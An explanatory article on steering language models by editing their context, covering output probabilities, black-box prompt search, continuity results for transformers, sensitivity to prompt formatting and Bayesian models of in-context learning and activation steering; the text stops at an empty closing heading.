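# Steering language models by editing their context, and searching for the right context

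## What it means to steer a language model through its context

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. Training sets the network's internal numbers, its weights. After training, the probabilities depend on the text the model receives, called the context. The context usually holds much more than the line a user has just typed. According to *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), its parts include the developer's standing instructions, documents fetched by a search, tool descriptions, records of earlier conversations, the current state of the user or the system, and the request itself. The prompt is the part that a user or developer writes.

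Steering a model through its context means changing this text, but not the model's weights, to bring the outputs closer to what someone wants. Each insertion, deletion, replacement or reordering is a context edit. People first made these edits by hand, calling it prompt engineering, and many still do. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers now automate much of the search because the manual version requires an expert and a lot of trial and error, and because even a change in punctuation or phrasing can affect a model's performance.

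### From a text to a probability

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these through its layers. Out of the last layer comes one number for every entry in the vocabulary, the logit. A higher logit means a likelier next token, and a formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v in context c, then

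p(v | c) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T), with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary.

T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between logits, and a high one shrinks them. The program running the model can then draw the next token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or always take the most likely token (greedy decoding).

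Suppose a reply can open with only two tokens, "Dear" and "Hi", with logits of 1.00 and 2.39. At temperature T = 1, "Dear" has a probability of 20%. At T = 2 it has 33%, at T = 0.5 about 6%, and under greedy decoding it never appears. No temperature will take it past 50%, because raising the temperature can at most make the two tokens equally likely. A change of context can reverse the gap between the logits, which would give "Dear" a probability of 80% at T = 1.

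One token isn't a reply. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, treat generation as a dynamical system whose state is the text so far: the program samples a token, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and goes on until it draws a special token that marks the end. The chain rule of probability therefore gives the probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, as a product:

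p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The output distribution p(y | c) is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs y in a given context c. An output can be the next token or the whole response.

Many current models generate reasoning before the visible reply. According to OpenAI's documentation, this reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, which take up room in the context but aren't visible to customers. For these models, the probability of a visible reply is a sum over all the reasoning that might have come before it. An edit may affect the reply mainly by changing that reasoning, but the steerer sees only the reply.

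### A support assistant that is too casual

Suppose a company runs a support assistant on a language model. About 20% of its replies are formal in tone, and the company would like 80%. Give every reply y a score u(y), equal to 1 if the reply is formal and 0 if it isn't. The objective for a context c is the average score of the replies that the context produces:

J(c) = Σ p(y | c) u(y), with the sum running over all possible replies y.

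The general task is to choose the context c that maximizes J(c). Mei and colleagues similarly formulate it as a search for the context with the highest expected reward. Conditioning means choosing the context so that the output distribution has the properties one wants.

Because u takes only the values 0 and 1, J(c) is simply the probability of a formal reply. It's one number per context: 0.20 for the instructions the company uses now, and some unknown number for every other set of instructions it might write. (Pushed to its maximum, J would make every reply formal. A company that really wants four in five can stop when J reaches 0.80, or minimise the distance between J and 0.80. Either way it has to find out what J is.)

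The company chooses only part of the context, because the customer's message is also in it. So a set of instructions should be judged by a J that averages over the messages customers send and the replies the model might give to each. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) uses the same double average as its objective, but with a loss to minimize instead of a score to maximize.

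Nobody can compute that average exactly, because it sums over all possible sequences, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. The company can only estimate it by generating replies and counting the formal ones. If 20 of 100 replies are formal, the estimate is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04, so the true rate could easily be 0.13 or 0.27. Distinguishing a prompt with a rate of 20% from one with a rate of 25% takes about 560 replies from each, if the difference is to be twice its standard error. Ten replies to each of ten messages generally give a less precise estimate than one reply to each of a hundred, because some messages draw a formal answer more readily than others.

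Some research on prompt search assumes there is no such noise. *PRESTO* (2025), a method for optimising instructions, follows earlier work in treating the model as deterministic, so that one prompt and one input always give the same output. That assumption fits several current models badly, because users can't lower the temperature to get greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Opus 5 model, a request with any temperature other than the default returns an error. AWS's model card, *Anthropic — Claude Fable 5*, requires a temperature of 1.0 or none at all. The evidence for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is less direct. According to LiteLLM, an open-source library for calling models, it takes no temperature setting while reasoning is on, and OpenAI's documentation rules out switching reasoning off. Greedy decoding would also measure the wrong thing here, because it gives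 only one reply per message. The rate for any single message would be 0 or 1, while the customers would still receive sampled replies.

### What the steerer may not know

The most obvious unknown is how the output distribution responds to the context. The company can write "use a formal tone" and guess which way J will move, but it can't tell from the wording whether J will end up at 0.5 or 0.95. Intuitions about language help, but they also mislead. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, give an imaginary example in which a reader assumes a comma in a prompt is meaningless, but correct comma placement was correlated with right answers to mathematics problems in the training data. They conclude that prompting should be treated as a behavioural science, in which researchers change the input and record the output. How far a small edit can move the distribution is a question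 of continuity, and whether any permitted edit gets to 80% depends on the reachable set.

The score u can be just as uncertain. Two people may disagree about whether a reply is formal if it opens with "Dear Ms Okafor" and closes with "no worries!". The company could score replies with a rule, such as whether they begin with "Dear", which is easy to apply but which an informal reply can also satisfy. It could also pay people to label the replies, or have a second language model, called a judge, grade them. Some people can't put a number on a reply but can say which of two they prefer, and that calls for a different kind of search.

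Model documentation sets out some of the limits on which contexts the steerer may use. Context windows are large but finite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's documentation page, gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. Other limits are more restrictive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that a request that supplies the opening of the model's reply returns an error. This rules out an obvious fix for the casual assistant, which is to start each reply with "Dear" and let the model continue. The guide tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt, the standing text at the head of the context, instead. It also warns that a request fails if the developer changes the system prompt in the middle of a conversation and then sends back the model's earlier reasoning.

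The company will have its own conditions, and it can't always tell from reading a prompt whether the prompt meets them. Li and colleagues describe limits on a prompt's length and on how much of it a search may rewrite, which are easy to check. *SPEAR* (2026), another prompt search method, allows a minimum score on a second measure, so that an optimiser can't improve one quality at the expense of another. If the company requires at least 90% of replies to resolve the customer's problem, it has to estimate that rate by sampling too.

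### Text, weights and activations

We can steer a language model by changing its context, its weights or its activations. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to how it affects performance on examples of the task. *A Survey for LLM Tuning Methods* (Nakajima, Kim and colleagues) describes fine-tuning and variants that need fewer computing resources, such as LoRA, which learns a compact correction to the weights instead of a full update. Other methods leave the weights alone and change the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular text, for instance by inserting extra vectors at every layer.

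Vector prompts, also called soft prompts, are a borderline case of steering through context. They are freely chosen embedding vectors placed in the context where word embeddings would go. They leave the model's weights unchanged, but a person could rarely type them because, as Soatto and colleagues point out, a mixture of token vectors is generally not the vector of any token.

The company running the support assistant can add an instruction that takes effect with the next conversation, and can withdraw it just as quickly. But the instruction takes up space in every request, and the customer's messages in the same context may counteract it. With fine-tuning, the company doesn't have to repeat the instruction in each request, but it needs training data and a model that it or its provider can retrain.

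### How much of the model the steerer can see

With text-only access, also called black-box access, the steerer sends contexts and reads outputs. Everything it learns about J comes from counting, as above.

Some models also reveal token probabilities, usually as logarithms for the most likely candidates at each position. In the toy case with two openings, a single request would then show the 20% for "Dear" that the company otherwise has to estimate from hundreds of replies. This helps less with real replies, whose tone depends on more than one token, but the probabilities still show whether an edit has changed the opening, and they do so with far fewer replies than counting requires. Nakajima and colleagues call models of this kind grey-box, and their examples include OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. That classification now seems dated. According to an error message quoted in a thread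 on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, though the user who quoted it still got some from GPT-5.1. Forum posts are weak evidence about a whole product line, but they are reason enough to test for this kind of access before planning around it.

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, which in practice mostly limits it to models whose developers have published them. A gradient shows how much a quantity, such as the logit of "Dear", would change if each number in the input embeddings changed slightly. This gives the steerer a direction for improvement without sampling any replies. But a prompt consists of whole tokens, and the steerer can't move a token slightly towards another, so for ordinary text the gradient is only a hint about which replacements to try.

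### Why this is black-box optimisation

An optimisation problem is a black box when the person solving it can evaluate the objective at points they choose but has no formula to solve or differentiate. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025) treats searching for a prompt through a provider's interface as a black-box problem, and adds that each evaluation is expensive and that the candidates are combinations of discrete tokens that must form readable, relevant sentences. Nakajima and colleagues point to derivative-free optimisation, which searches for the best solution without gradients, as the natural toolkit.

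The label partly applies even to a company that has the model's weights. The company can write J as a sum over all possible replies, where the network computes each reply's probability. But the sum has 10⁵⁰⁰ terms, too many to evaluate, and u may be a customer-service manager's opinion, which has no derivative.

The steerer picks a context, generates replies, scores them and gets a noisy estimate of J for that context. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for models available only through an interface, in which the search maximises the average score on one set of examples and the researchers report the result on another set not used in the search. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so comparing two prompts on 560 replies each, at 500 tokens a reply, costs about $22 for the output alone. Testing a hundred candidates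 at the same precision would cost about $1,100. This is why *SPEAR* includes a cap on the number of evaluations in its definition of the problem.

Each evaluation gives the steerer the replies themselves and a score for each, whereas a textbook black box returns only a number. According to *SPEAR*, most existing optimisers reduce these to an average or a short written critique before proposing the next prompt. A person who reads thirty of the assistant's replies might notice that nearly all the casual ones went to customers who wrote casually themselves, and could edit the prompt to address that pattern, which the 20% figure doesn't show.

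## How far a small edit moves the output distribution

Suppose the company changes one line of the support assistant's prompt from "use a formal tone" to "keep a formal tone". Before paying for hundreds of replies, it would like to know whether the change could matter. A language model is a smooth function in the mathematical sense, but whether this implies that small edits have small effects depends on what "small" means.

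A small edit can be a slight change to an embedding vector, which changes the output probabilities only slightly, at a rate we can compute with calculus. It can also be an edit that replaces a small share of the tokens, such as 3 out of 300. A model is continuous in this second sense if we can keep the change in its output distribution below any chosen amount by replacing a low enough share of the tokens.

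Total variation distance is the usual measure of how far a distribution has moved. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If an edit raises the probability of opening with "Dear" from 20% to 25% and lowers the probability of "Hi" from 80% to 75%, the distance between the two distributions over opening words is 0.05. Formal replies are a set of outcomes, so an edit can't change the company's objective J, the probability of a formal reply, by more than the total variation distance between the distributions over whole replies before and after the edit.

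### Nudging the embeddings

The Lipschitz constant of a function describes how steep it can get. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for any inputs x and y, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y. For the function 3x, L is 3. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant over the whole number line, because it gets steeper without limit as x grows, but between −10 and 10 it has a constant of 20. Functions like this are called locally but not globally Lipschitz.

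Attention, which carries information between tokens in a transformer, behaves the same way. For each token i, it computes a weighted average over the tokens j, where the weight on token j is proportional to exp(xᵢ·Axⱼ). Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' current vectors and A is a learned matrix. If all the vectors become ten times longer, the same small change to one of them can change the scores xᵢ·Axⱼ ten times as much. A given shift in the weights also moves the average ten times as far, because the vectors being averaged are longer. The steepness can therefore grow a hundredfold, so no single L covers vectors of every length. Researchers who want to control this constant typically modify the architecture (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026, *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*), which doesn't help someone steering an existing model.

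In practice the vectors can't grow without limit. Normalisation layers rescale them before they reach attention, and Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, point out that the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded anyway. For vectors no longer than some radius R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved an upper limit. A single head of masked attention, the kind that text generators use, has a Lipschitz constant of at most

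√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n),

where n is the number of tokens, V is the learned matrix that multiplies the average, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With R fixed, the limit grows with the square root of the context length, so a context 100 times as long allows attention to be about 10 times as steep.

The square root comes from how Castin and colleagues measure distance: they take the square root of the sum of the squared movements of all n token vectors. If every token attends only to one particular token, a small change of size d to that token moves each of the n outputs by about d (leaving V aside), so the total distance is about √n × d. Each output moves no further than it would in a short context.

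Castin and colleagues also measured the steepness on real text. They ran BERT and GPT-2, two small, older models, on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT's attention layers, the steepness grew roughly with the fourth root of n, so a passage sixteen times as long only doubled it. With specially constructed vectors, it grew with the square root of n, which shows that the worst-case growth can occur. In the trained GPT-2, however, the steepness sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because vector length was correlated with passage length, so R wasn't fixed.

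These constants are for single layers, and we multiply them to get a limit for a stack of layers. Twelve layers with a constant of 10 each would have an overall constant of 10¹². Probabilities can't change by more than 1, so a constant this large guarantees nothing unless the nudge is extremely small.

### What lies between two words

Even a good constant would be of limited use for editing text, because there are no words between two neighbouring embeddings. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 points scattered through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Gradient descent takes a small step in the direction of improvement, recalculates the slope and takes another. On text, the first small step ends at a vector that doesn't belong to any token. If the steerer rounds it to the nearest token, the search is back at the word it started from. If the steerer instead takes a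 step long enough to reach a different word, the slope at the starting point may no longer be a good guide. (Vector prompts avoid this by keeping the vector wherever it lands.)

Researchers can still feed a model the vectors between word embeddings. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, did this with six models of up to about 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral. They mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in different proportions and used the mixture in place of a word in questions. When they asked whether the mixture was red, Llama 3 moved smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of banana increased. It classed every mixture as a fruit. When they asked for the most common colour, Llama 3 and some of the other models answered "green" for some of the intermediate mixtures.

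Marro and colleagues conclude that language models assign meaning to the space between words. The lack of jumps in the output is weak evidence for this, because the network is a continuous function of its input vectors and must pass through intermediate values. They take the answer "green" as a sign that the models know of a fruit between an apple and a banana, but apples and unripe bananas can both be green, so the models may just be giving a colour that suits both.

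Their larger test, with 50 pairs of words, 200 yes-or-no questions and 40 steps between the words of each pair, shows more clearly how orderly the space is. About 40% of the cases dropped out because the two versions of the question had different numbers of tokens. If the length of the path between two words and the range the answer covers are both scaled to 1, an answer that changes at a steady rate has a maximum slope of 1. The average maximum slope in the experiment was 6.2, steep enough to cover the whole range in about a sixth of the path. In 21% of the cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 5 percentage points outside the range between its values at the two real words.

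This second figure is a problem for choosing words by gradient. If the probability of "yes" is 60% for one word and 40% for another, but rises to 70% a short way from the first toward the second, following the slope at the first word leads to a swap that lowers the probability.

Marro and colleagues also varied the weight of individual tokens in attention's average. They gave Llama 3 a sentence with the word "apple" repeated four times, gradually reduced the weight of those tokens, and asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned. Depending on the weight, the most likely answer was 4, 3, 2 or 1, although the number of tokens stayed the same. Across 200 counting tasks, the models produced nearly three times as many distinct counts as they would have if only whole tokens mattered. Models evidently respond in a graded way to inputs that did not appear in training, but a prompt cannot directly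 set the weight of a token.

### Replacing a few tokens in a long context

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about edits to the text itself. For any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that if two contexts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in at most a share δ of their positions, then the probability of each possible next token differs by at most ε between them.

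The threshold δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the context. If δ were 1%, it would cover 3 replacements in a context of 300 tokens and 1,000 in a context of 100,000. A fixed number of replacements therefore has less effect as the context grows, as long as the last token stays the same. The theorem limits the change in each token's probability separately, but because the vocabulary is finite, it also holds for total variation distance with a smaller δ.

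The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the type used in nearly all current text generators, in which each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. It requires the operations inside each layer to be continuous and the positional encoding, the numbers that mark each token's position, to stay within fixed limits however long the context gets. The widely used rotary encoding meets the second requirement, but a variant of attention that multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the context length does not. When Pasten and colleagues put this variant into their test models, the models became markedly more sensitive to small edits.

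The proof works because attention takes averages. All the vectors are bounded, so each token's weight, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, lies between two positive numbers c and C. Replacing at most δn tokens therefore affects at most δnC of the weight, out of a total of at least nc. This share is at most δC/c, which doesn't depend on n and can be made as small as we like by choosing a small enough δ. So the average at the last position hardly changes. The last token itself has to stay the same because each layer combines this average with the token's own vector, which averaging doesn't dilute.

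That deals with one layer. In the next layer's input, nearly all the vectors have shifted a little and a few have shifted a lot, so the proof needs an assumption that holds at every layer. Pasten and colleagues assume that most positions, including the last, have nearly the same vector in both contexts. They show that if this is true of a layer's inputs, it is also true of its outputs.

Michael Hahn proved an earlier continuity result in 2020 for models in which every token attends to the whole text. In those models, replacing one of n tokens changes the other positions by an amount of order 1/n. Causal masking, the rule that tokens attend only backwards, makes the problem harder because early tokens average over so few positions, two for the second token and three for the third. If all the weights are equal, replacing the first token shifts the average at position 2 by half of the original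 change, at position 3 by a third, and so on. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the last token's average in the next layer then shifts by (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000)/1000, or about 0.0075, of the original change. Without masking, it would shift by 0.001.

Pasten and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding a short stretch at the start of the context from the averaging argument. The vectors there may change a lot, but they make up only a small fraction of what the last token attends to. Later positions follow enough tokens for the argument to work.

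None of this gives a value for δ, and the one the proof would supply could be extremely small. The share δC/c is small only if δ is well below c/C. For GPT-2 and BERT, Castin and colleagues estimated that a quantity limiting how widely attention scores can vary is on the order of 100 to 1,000. Even at 100, C/c would be at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, if token vectors could point in any direction. Replacing one token changes a share 1/n of an n-token context, so a guarantee based on that ratio would apply only to contexts of around 10⁸⁷ tokens or more. Real token vectors vary much less than this, so the true threshold for δ is probably far higher, but only experiments can show whether it's high enough to matter for prompts of ordinary length.

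### Two tests of the theorem

Pasten and colleagues instructed models to complete a sequence of 0s and 1s, then gave them 190 zeros. They randomly flipped some of the zeros to ones, but never the last one in the sequence, and checked whether the models still continued with a zero. They generated 100 altered sequences for each level of change. With one symbol flipped, no model changed its prediction in any of the 100 sequences. With nine flipped, about 5% of the sequence, nearly all the models still never changed their prediction, but Microsoft's phi-4 was an exception. GPT-2 and its larger version, GPT-2-XL, were sometimes more sensitive than much bigger models.

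These results fit the theorem, but they would also fit a model that simply predicted well, since 0 is still the best guess after 189 0s and a single 1. The test also recorded only each model's next token, so it couldn't detect a fall in the probability of 0 from 99% to 60%. Random flips are also a mild test, because a search for the most disruptive edit would probably find a more damaging one.

Flips near the end of the sequence changed the prediction most often, flips in the middle less often, and flips near the start almost never. The theorem does not predict this pattern, because it treats every position before the last alike. The early tokens are also the ones that make the proof difficult, even though flipping them almost never changed the prediction. If the pattern carries over to ordinary text, a few casual words in the customer's message, at the end of the context, may affect the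 assistant's tone more than a few words in the instructions at the start.

The other test is more demanding because the edit changes the correct answer. Pasten and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 100 Python functions, one valid and one with a syntax error. The versions differed in a single token, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. The models were given two solved examples and then had to say whether the function would compile. Phi-4 gave the same answer to both versions every time. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers for 21% of the pairs. Google's larger Gemma 3 models were more sensitive than the smaller ones. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better but still had error rates of 20% or more.

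Continuity predicts this behaviour for very similar prompts, but we'd also expect it from models that are bad at spotting syntax errors. On functions of fewer than 100 tokens, instruction-trained models failed on at least 15% of the pairs, and base models, which lack that training, failed on more than 80%. Both kinds have much the same architecture and were tested on edits of the same size, so the training must account for much of the difference. δ therefore depends heavily on the weights, and we can't infer its value for newer models from figures for models from 2024 and early 2025.

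### A small shift can still change the reply

An edit that moves the output distribution only slightly can still change the reply completely. Suppose a model gives "Dear" a probability of 52.5% and "Hi" 47.5%. The gap between their logits is ln(52.5/47.5), or about 0.1. An edit that moves the gap by 0.2 in favour of "Hi" swaps the two probabilities. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.05, but under greedy decoding every reply will now open with "Hi" instead of "Dear".

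With sampling, the same edit changes the opening of about 5 replies in 100. The effect was large under greedy decoding because "Dear" had only a narrow lead before the edit. If no token's probability moves by more than ε, a token that leads all others by more than 2ε stays in front. So edits that shift the distribution equally can have very different effects on greedy output, depending on how far the top token led beforehand.

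With sampling, small differences accumulate over a reply. Suppose an edit moves each next-token distribution by a total variation distance of 0.01 when the text generated so far is the same. The two distributions can then be sampled together so that the tokens agree 99% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. Over a 200-token reply, the chance that the two samples stay identical is only guaranteed to be at least 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the distributions over whole replies could be as much as 0.87 apart.

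The continuity theorem is of little help once two replies diverge. While the replies agree, each new token reduces the fraction of the context that differs. At the first disagreement, the two contexts end in different tokens, and the theorem no longer covers the next prediction.

J can't change by more than the distance between the distributions over whole replies, so a limit of 0.87 on that distance is almost useless to the company. To guarantee that J would stay within 0.05 over 200 tokens, the company would need a distance of no more than about 0.00026 per token. This is a worst case. J may hardly change even when almost every reply is worded differently, because two replies can differ in most of their words and be equally formal. The change in J depends on whether the differences between the replies affect their tone, which the distance between distributions doesn't measure.

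### Changes of format

Formatting changes are a good test of how useful smoothness is in practice, because they alter the text but are supposed to preserve its meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar of plausible prompt formats. It varies the separator after a label such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalisation of labels, and the numbering of answer options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models were versions of LLaMA-2 and Falcon, with a separate test of GPT-3.5.

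The median accuracy gap between the best and worst prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B had a gap of 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction training. Formatting also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant. No format was universally good, because a format's performance on one model was only weakly related to its performance on another.

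A gap of 76 points could still fit a continuous model, because accuracy here mostly means that the right answer had the highest probability among the valid options. As with greedy decoding, a small shift in probability can change which answer comes first. If a model is close to undecided on most questions, a shift of 0.05 in each distribution could turn most of its right answers into wrong ones, while the accuracy of sampled answers would change by only 5 points. Accuracy figures alone don't show how much of the gap comes from large shifts and how much from close decisions.

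Many of these edits also fall outside the theorem because they can change the prompt's length. A new separator or a label in capitals can take more tokens than the old one. The theorem compares contexts position by position, so one extra token near the start shifts everything after it, and almost every position may then count as different. The shift itself may be harmless. When Marro and colleagues moved the positions of whole sentences by up to ten places without changing the words, the outputs hardly changed.

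The condition on the last token can fail too. Sclar and colleagues used prompts that end with an empty answer field, so changing the separator after "Answer" can change the last token. This matters less with a chat model if the software ends the context with the same marker whatever the developer writes.

Some format changes do satisfy all the conditions. Suppose a 600-token prompt contains five worked examples and a question, each with three labels, and the developer replaces the colon after every label except the last with a dash. If each colon and each dash is one token, the edit replaces 17 tokens, just under 3% of the prompt. The theorem applies to this edit, but it limits the effect only if 3% is below δ. If an edit like this moves a next-token probability by more than ε, then δ for that ε must be lower than 3%, and the theorem does not limit the edit's effect on a prompt of this length.

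The figures from Sclar and colleagues are for models from 2023 and earlier, and formatting may have a larger or smaller effect on current models. The support company can measure the effect on its own prompt by writing it in ten equivalent formats and counting the formal replies to each. With 560 replies per format, at the earlier example's price of two cents a reply for Claude Fable 5.2, the output would cost about $112.

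## Predicting which way an edit will push

A limit on how far an edit can move the output distribution doesn't give the direction of the move. The company can guess that "use a formal tone" will raise J, but it also needs to judge less obvious edits, such as adding three sample replies. One way to predict the direction is to treat the context as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. A legal letter and a chat between friends continue differently, so a model trained to predict text does better if its predictions depend on the kind of text. The model then behaves as if it held beliefs about the kind of text, and each piece of context shifts them. A "belief" here is only a probability implied by the model's outputs.

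### Adding up the evidence

Let h be the hypothesis that the context comes from a formal exchange, and h′ the hypothesis that it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the belief in h after the context c:

p(h | c) = p(c | h) p(h) / p(c).

Here p(h) is the prior, the belief before any evidence, and p(c | h) is the likelihood, the probability of finding this context in a formal exchange. The same rule holds for h′. If we divide one equation by the other, p(c) cancels, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

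log [p(h | c) / p(h′ | c)] = log [p(h) / p(h′)] + log [p(c | h) / p(c | h′)].

The log-odds after reading the context equal the log-odds before reading it plus the evidence, which is the log-likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The S-shaped sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−L)), converts log-odds L into a probability.

An edit therefore pushes towards h if the added text is more common in formal exchanges than in others, whatever it literally means. This is how the comma in Holtzman and Tan's imaginary example could matter. If the context has several pieces, the evidence is the sum of one term per piece, each calculated given the pieces before it. A second instruction to be formal usually adds less than the first, because texts that contain the first often contain the second anyway.

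Suppose a behaviour starts with prior odds of 1 to 999, and every example of it in the context adds 0.5 nats of evidence.

| Examples in the context | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| 5 | −4.41 | 1.2% |
| 10 | −1.91 | 13% |
| 14 | 0.09 | 52% |
| 18 | 2.09 | 89% |
| 25 | 5.59 | 99.6% |

Each example multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 1.65. But the first five examples raise its probability by about 1 percentage point, and examples 11 to 14 raise it by 39. Someone who tries five examples and generates 100 replies has a 30% chance of never seeing the behaviour, and might conclude that examples don't work. If they then try 20 examples, the behaviour appears in 96% of replies, which looks like a sudden switch even though the odds grew by the same factor with each example.

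It therefore makes sense to compare edits by their effect on the log-odds. An edit that adds 0.5 nats raises a rate of 20% to 29%, but a rate of 1% only to 1.6%. The company needs 2.77 nats to get from 20% to 80% if all replies in formal exchanges are formal and all other replies are casual. It needs 3.89 nats if 10% of replies in formal exchanges are casual and 10% of replies elsewhere are formal.

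### The curve in real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether models follow curves like this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions with answers that fitted a persona, then asked it a new question. The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each had 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half and "No" to the rest, so a model couldn't match the persona by always agreeing. The researchers read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the logits.

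They also steered the model's activations. To build a steering vector, they took the average activations for answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average for answers that don't. They then added m times this vector to the activations at one layer. Their model of the combined effect is

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m,

where N is the number of examples, b is the prior log-odds, γ sets the amount of evidence, α sets how quickly it diminishes and a is the strength of the steering vector.

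With α = 0, every example counts equally, as in the table. With α = 0.5, four times as many examples give only twice the evidence. If we choose γ so that the behaviour still reaches 50% at 14 examples, it has a probability of 26% after 10 examples and 72% after 18, so the change is more gradual. Bayes' rule doesn't supply this discount. Bigelow and colleagues added it because earlier studies had found that a model's predictions improve as a power of the context length. (Some departure from the simple sum is unavoidable in very long contexts. A fixed share of the examples would carry more and more evidence as the context grew, which the continuity theorem rules out.)

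Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds at every N, which moves the S-shaped curve left or right. In the example with α = 0.5, two nats of steering would lower N* from 14 to 7.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants for each persona using results at some steering strengths, then predicted the results at others. The average correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for N*. The formula did about as well on versions of Qwen and Gemma of similar size, although the correlation for N* was 0.91 on Qwen. It also fitted the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples. For traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation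 fell to 0.87.

These correlations are impressive for such a short formula, but the predictions covered new steering strengths for personas already used in fitting, so they don't show that the formula can predict the effect of a new persona or a new wording. The formula also describes averages over many contexts, and a single context can behave differently. It is a logistic regression on m and a power of N, and its good fit shows that the effects of examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale. A Bayesian learner would produce this pattern, but other mechanisms might too. The paper treats steering as a change in the prior, but an instruction that contributed the same evidence in every context would give the same formula.

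The steering term also works only within a limited range. When m was too large, the answers drifted towards 50% whatever the context contained. Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct.

The support company can't add vectors to a hosted model's activations, but it can set m to 0 and fit the other three constants to the rates it measures with different numbers of sample replies. It should avoid relying on very low rates, because the standard error of the log-odds for a rate measured from 100 replies is about 1 nat at a rate of 1%, compared with 0.2 nats at 50%.

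### How a model's activations represent a belief

The formula places a belief on a straight line between two hypotheses. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examines a case with a continuous range of possibilities. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model without instruction training, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution that had generated the list. The researchers could therefore read the model's belief about the mean and spread from its output and compare it with its activations.

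When Sarfati and colleagues kept the spread at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. The direction that raises the mean near 300 is therefore different from the one that raises it near 700. To move the mean from 300 to 500, they steered the model in a straight line towards the activations for 700. The output reached a mean of 500, but its spread became much too wide. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. Steering in a straight line can evidently change more than the property it targets. For yes-or-no answers, where Bigelow and colleagues got good predictions, a straight line may be close enough over a short range.

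Sarfati and colleagues also switched the list's mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's mean soon followed, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A learner that assumed the whole list came from one fixed distribution would have put the mean at only 336 after 100 new numbers. The model's faster response suggests that it allows for a change of source, so recent evidence can count for more than it would in a simple sum. If text works the same way, a formal instruction late in a casual conversation could take effect quickly but make the replies more varied for a while. This is a guess, because the experiment covered only numbers.

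### Turning one piece of context up or down

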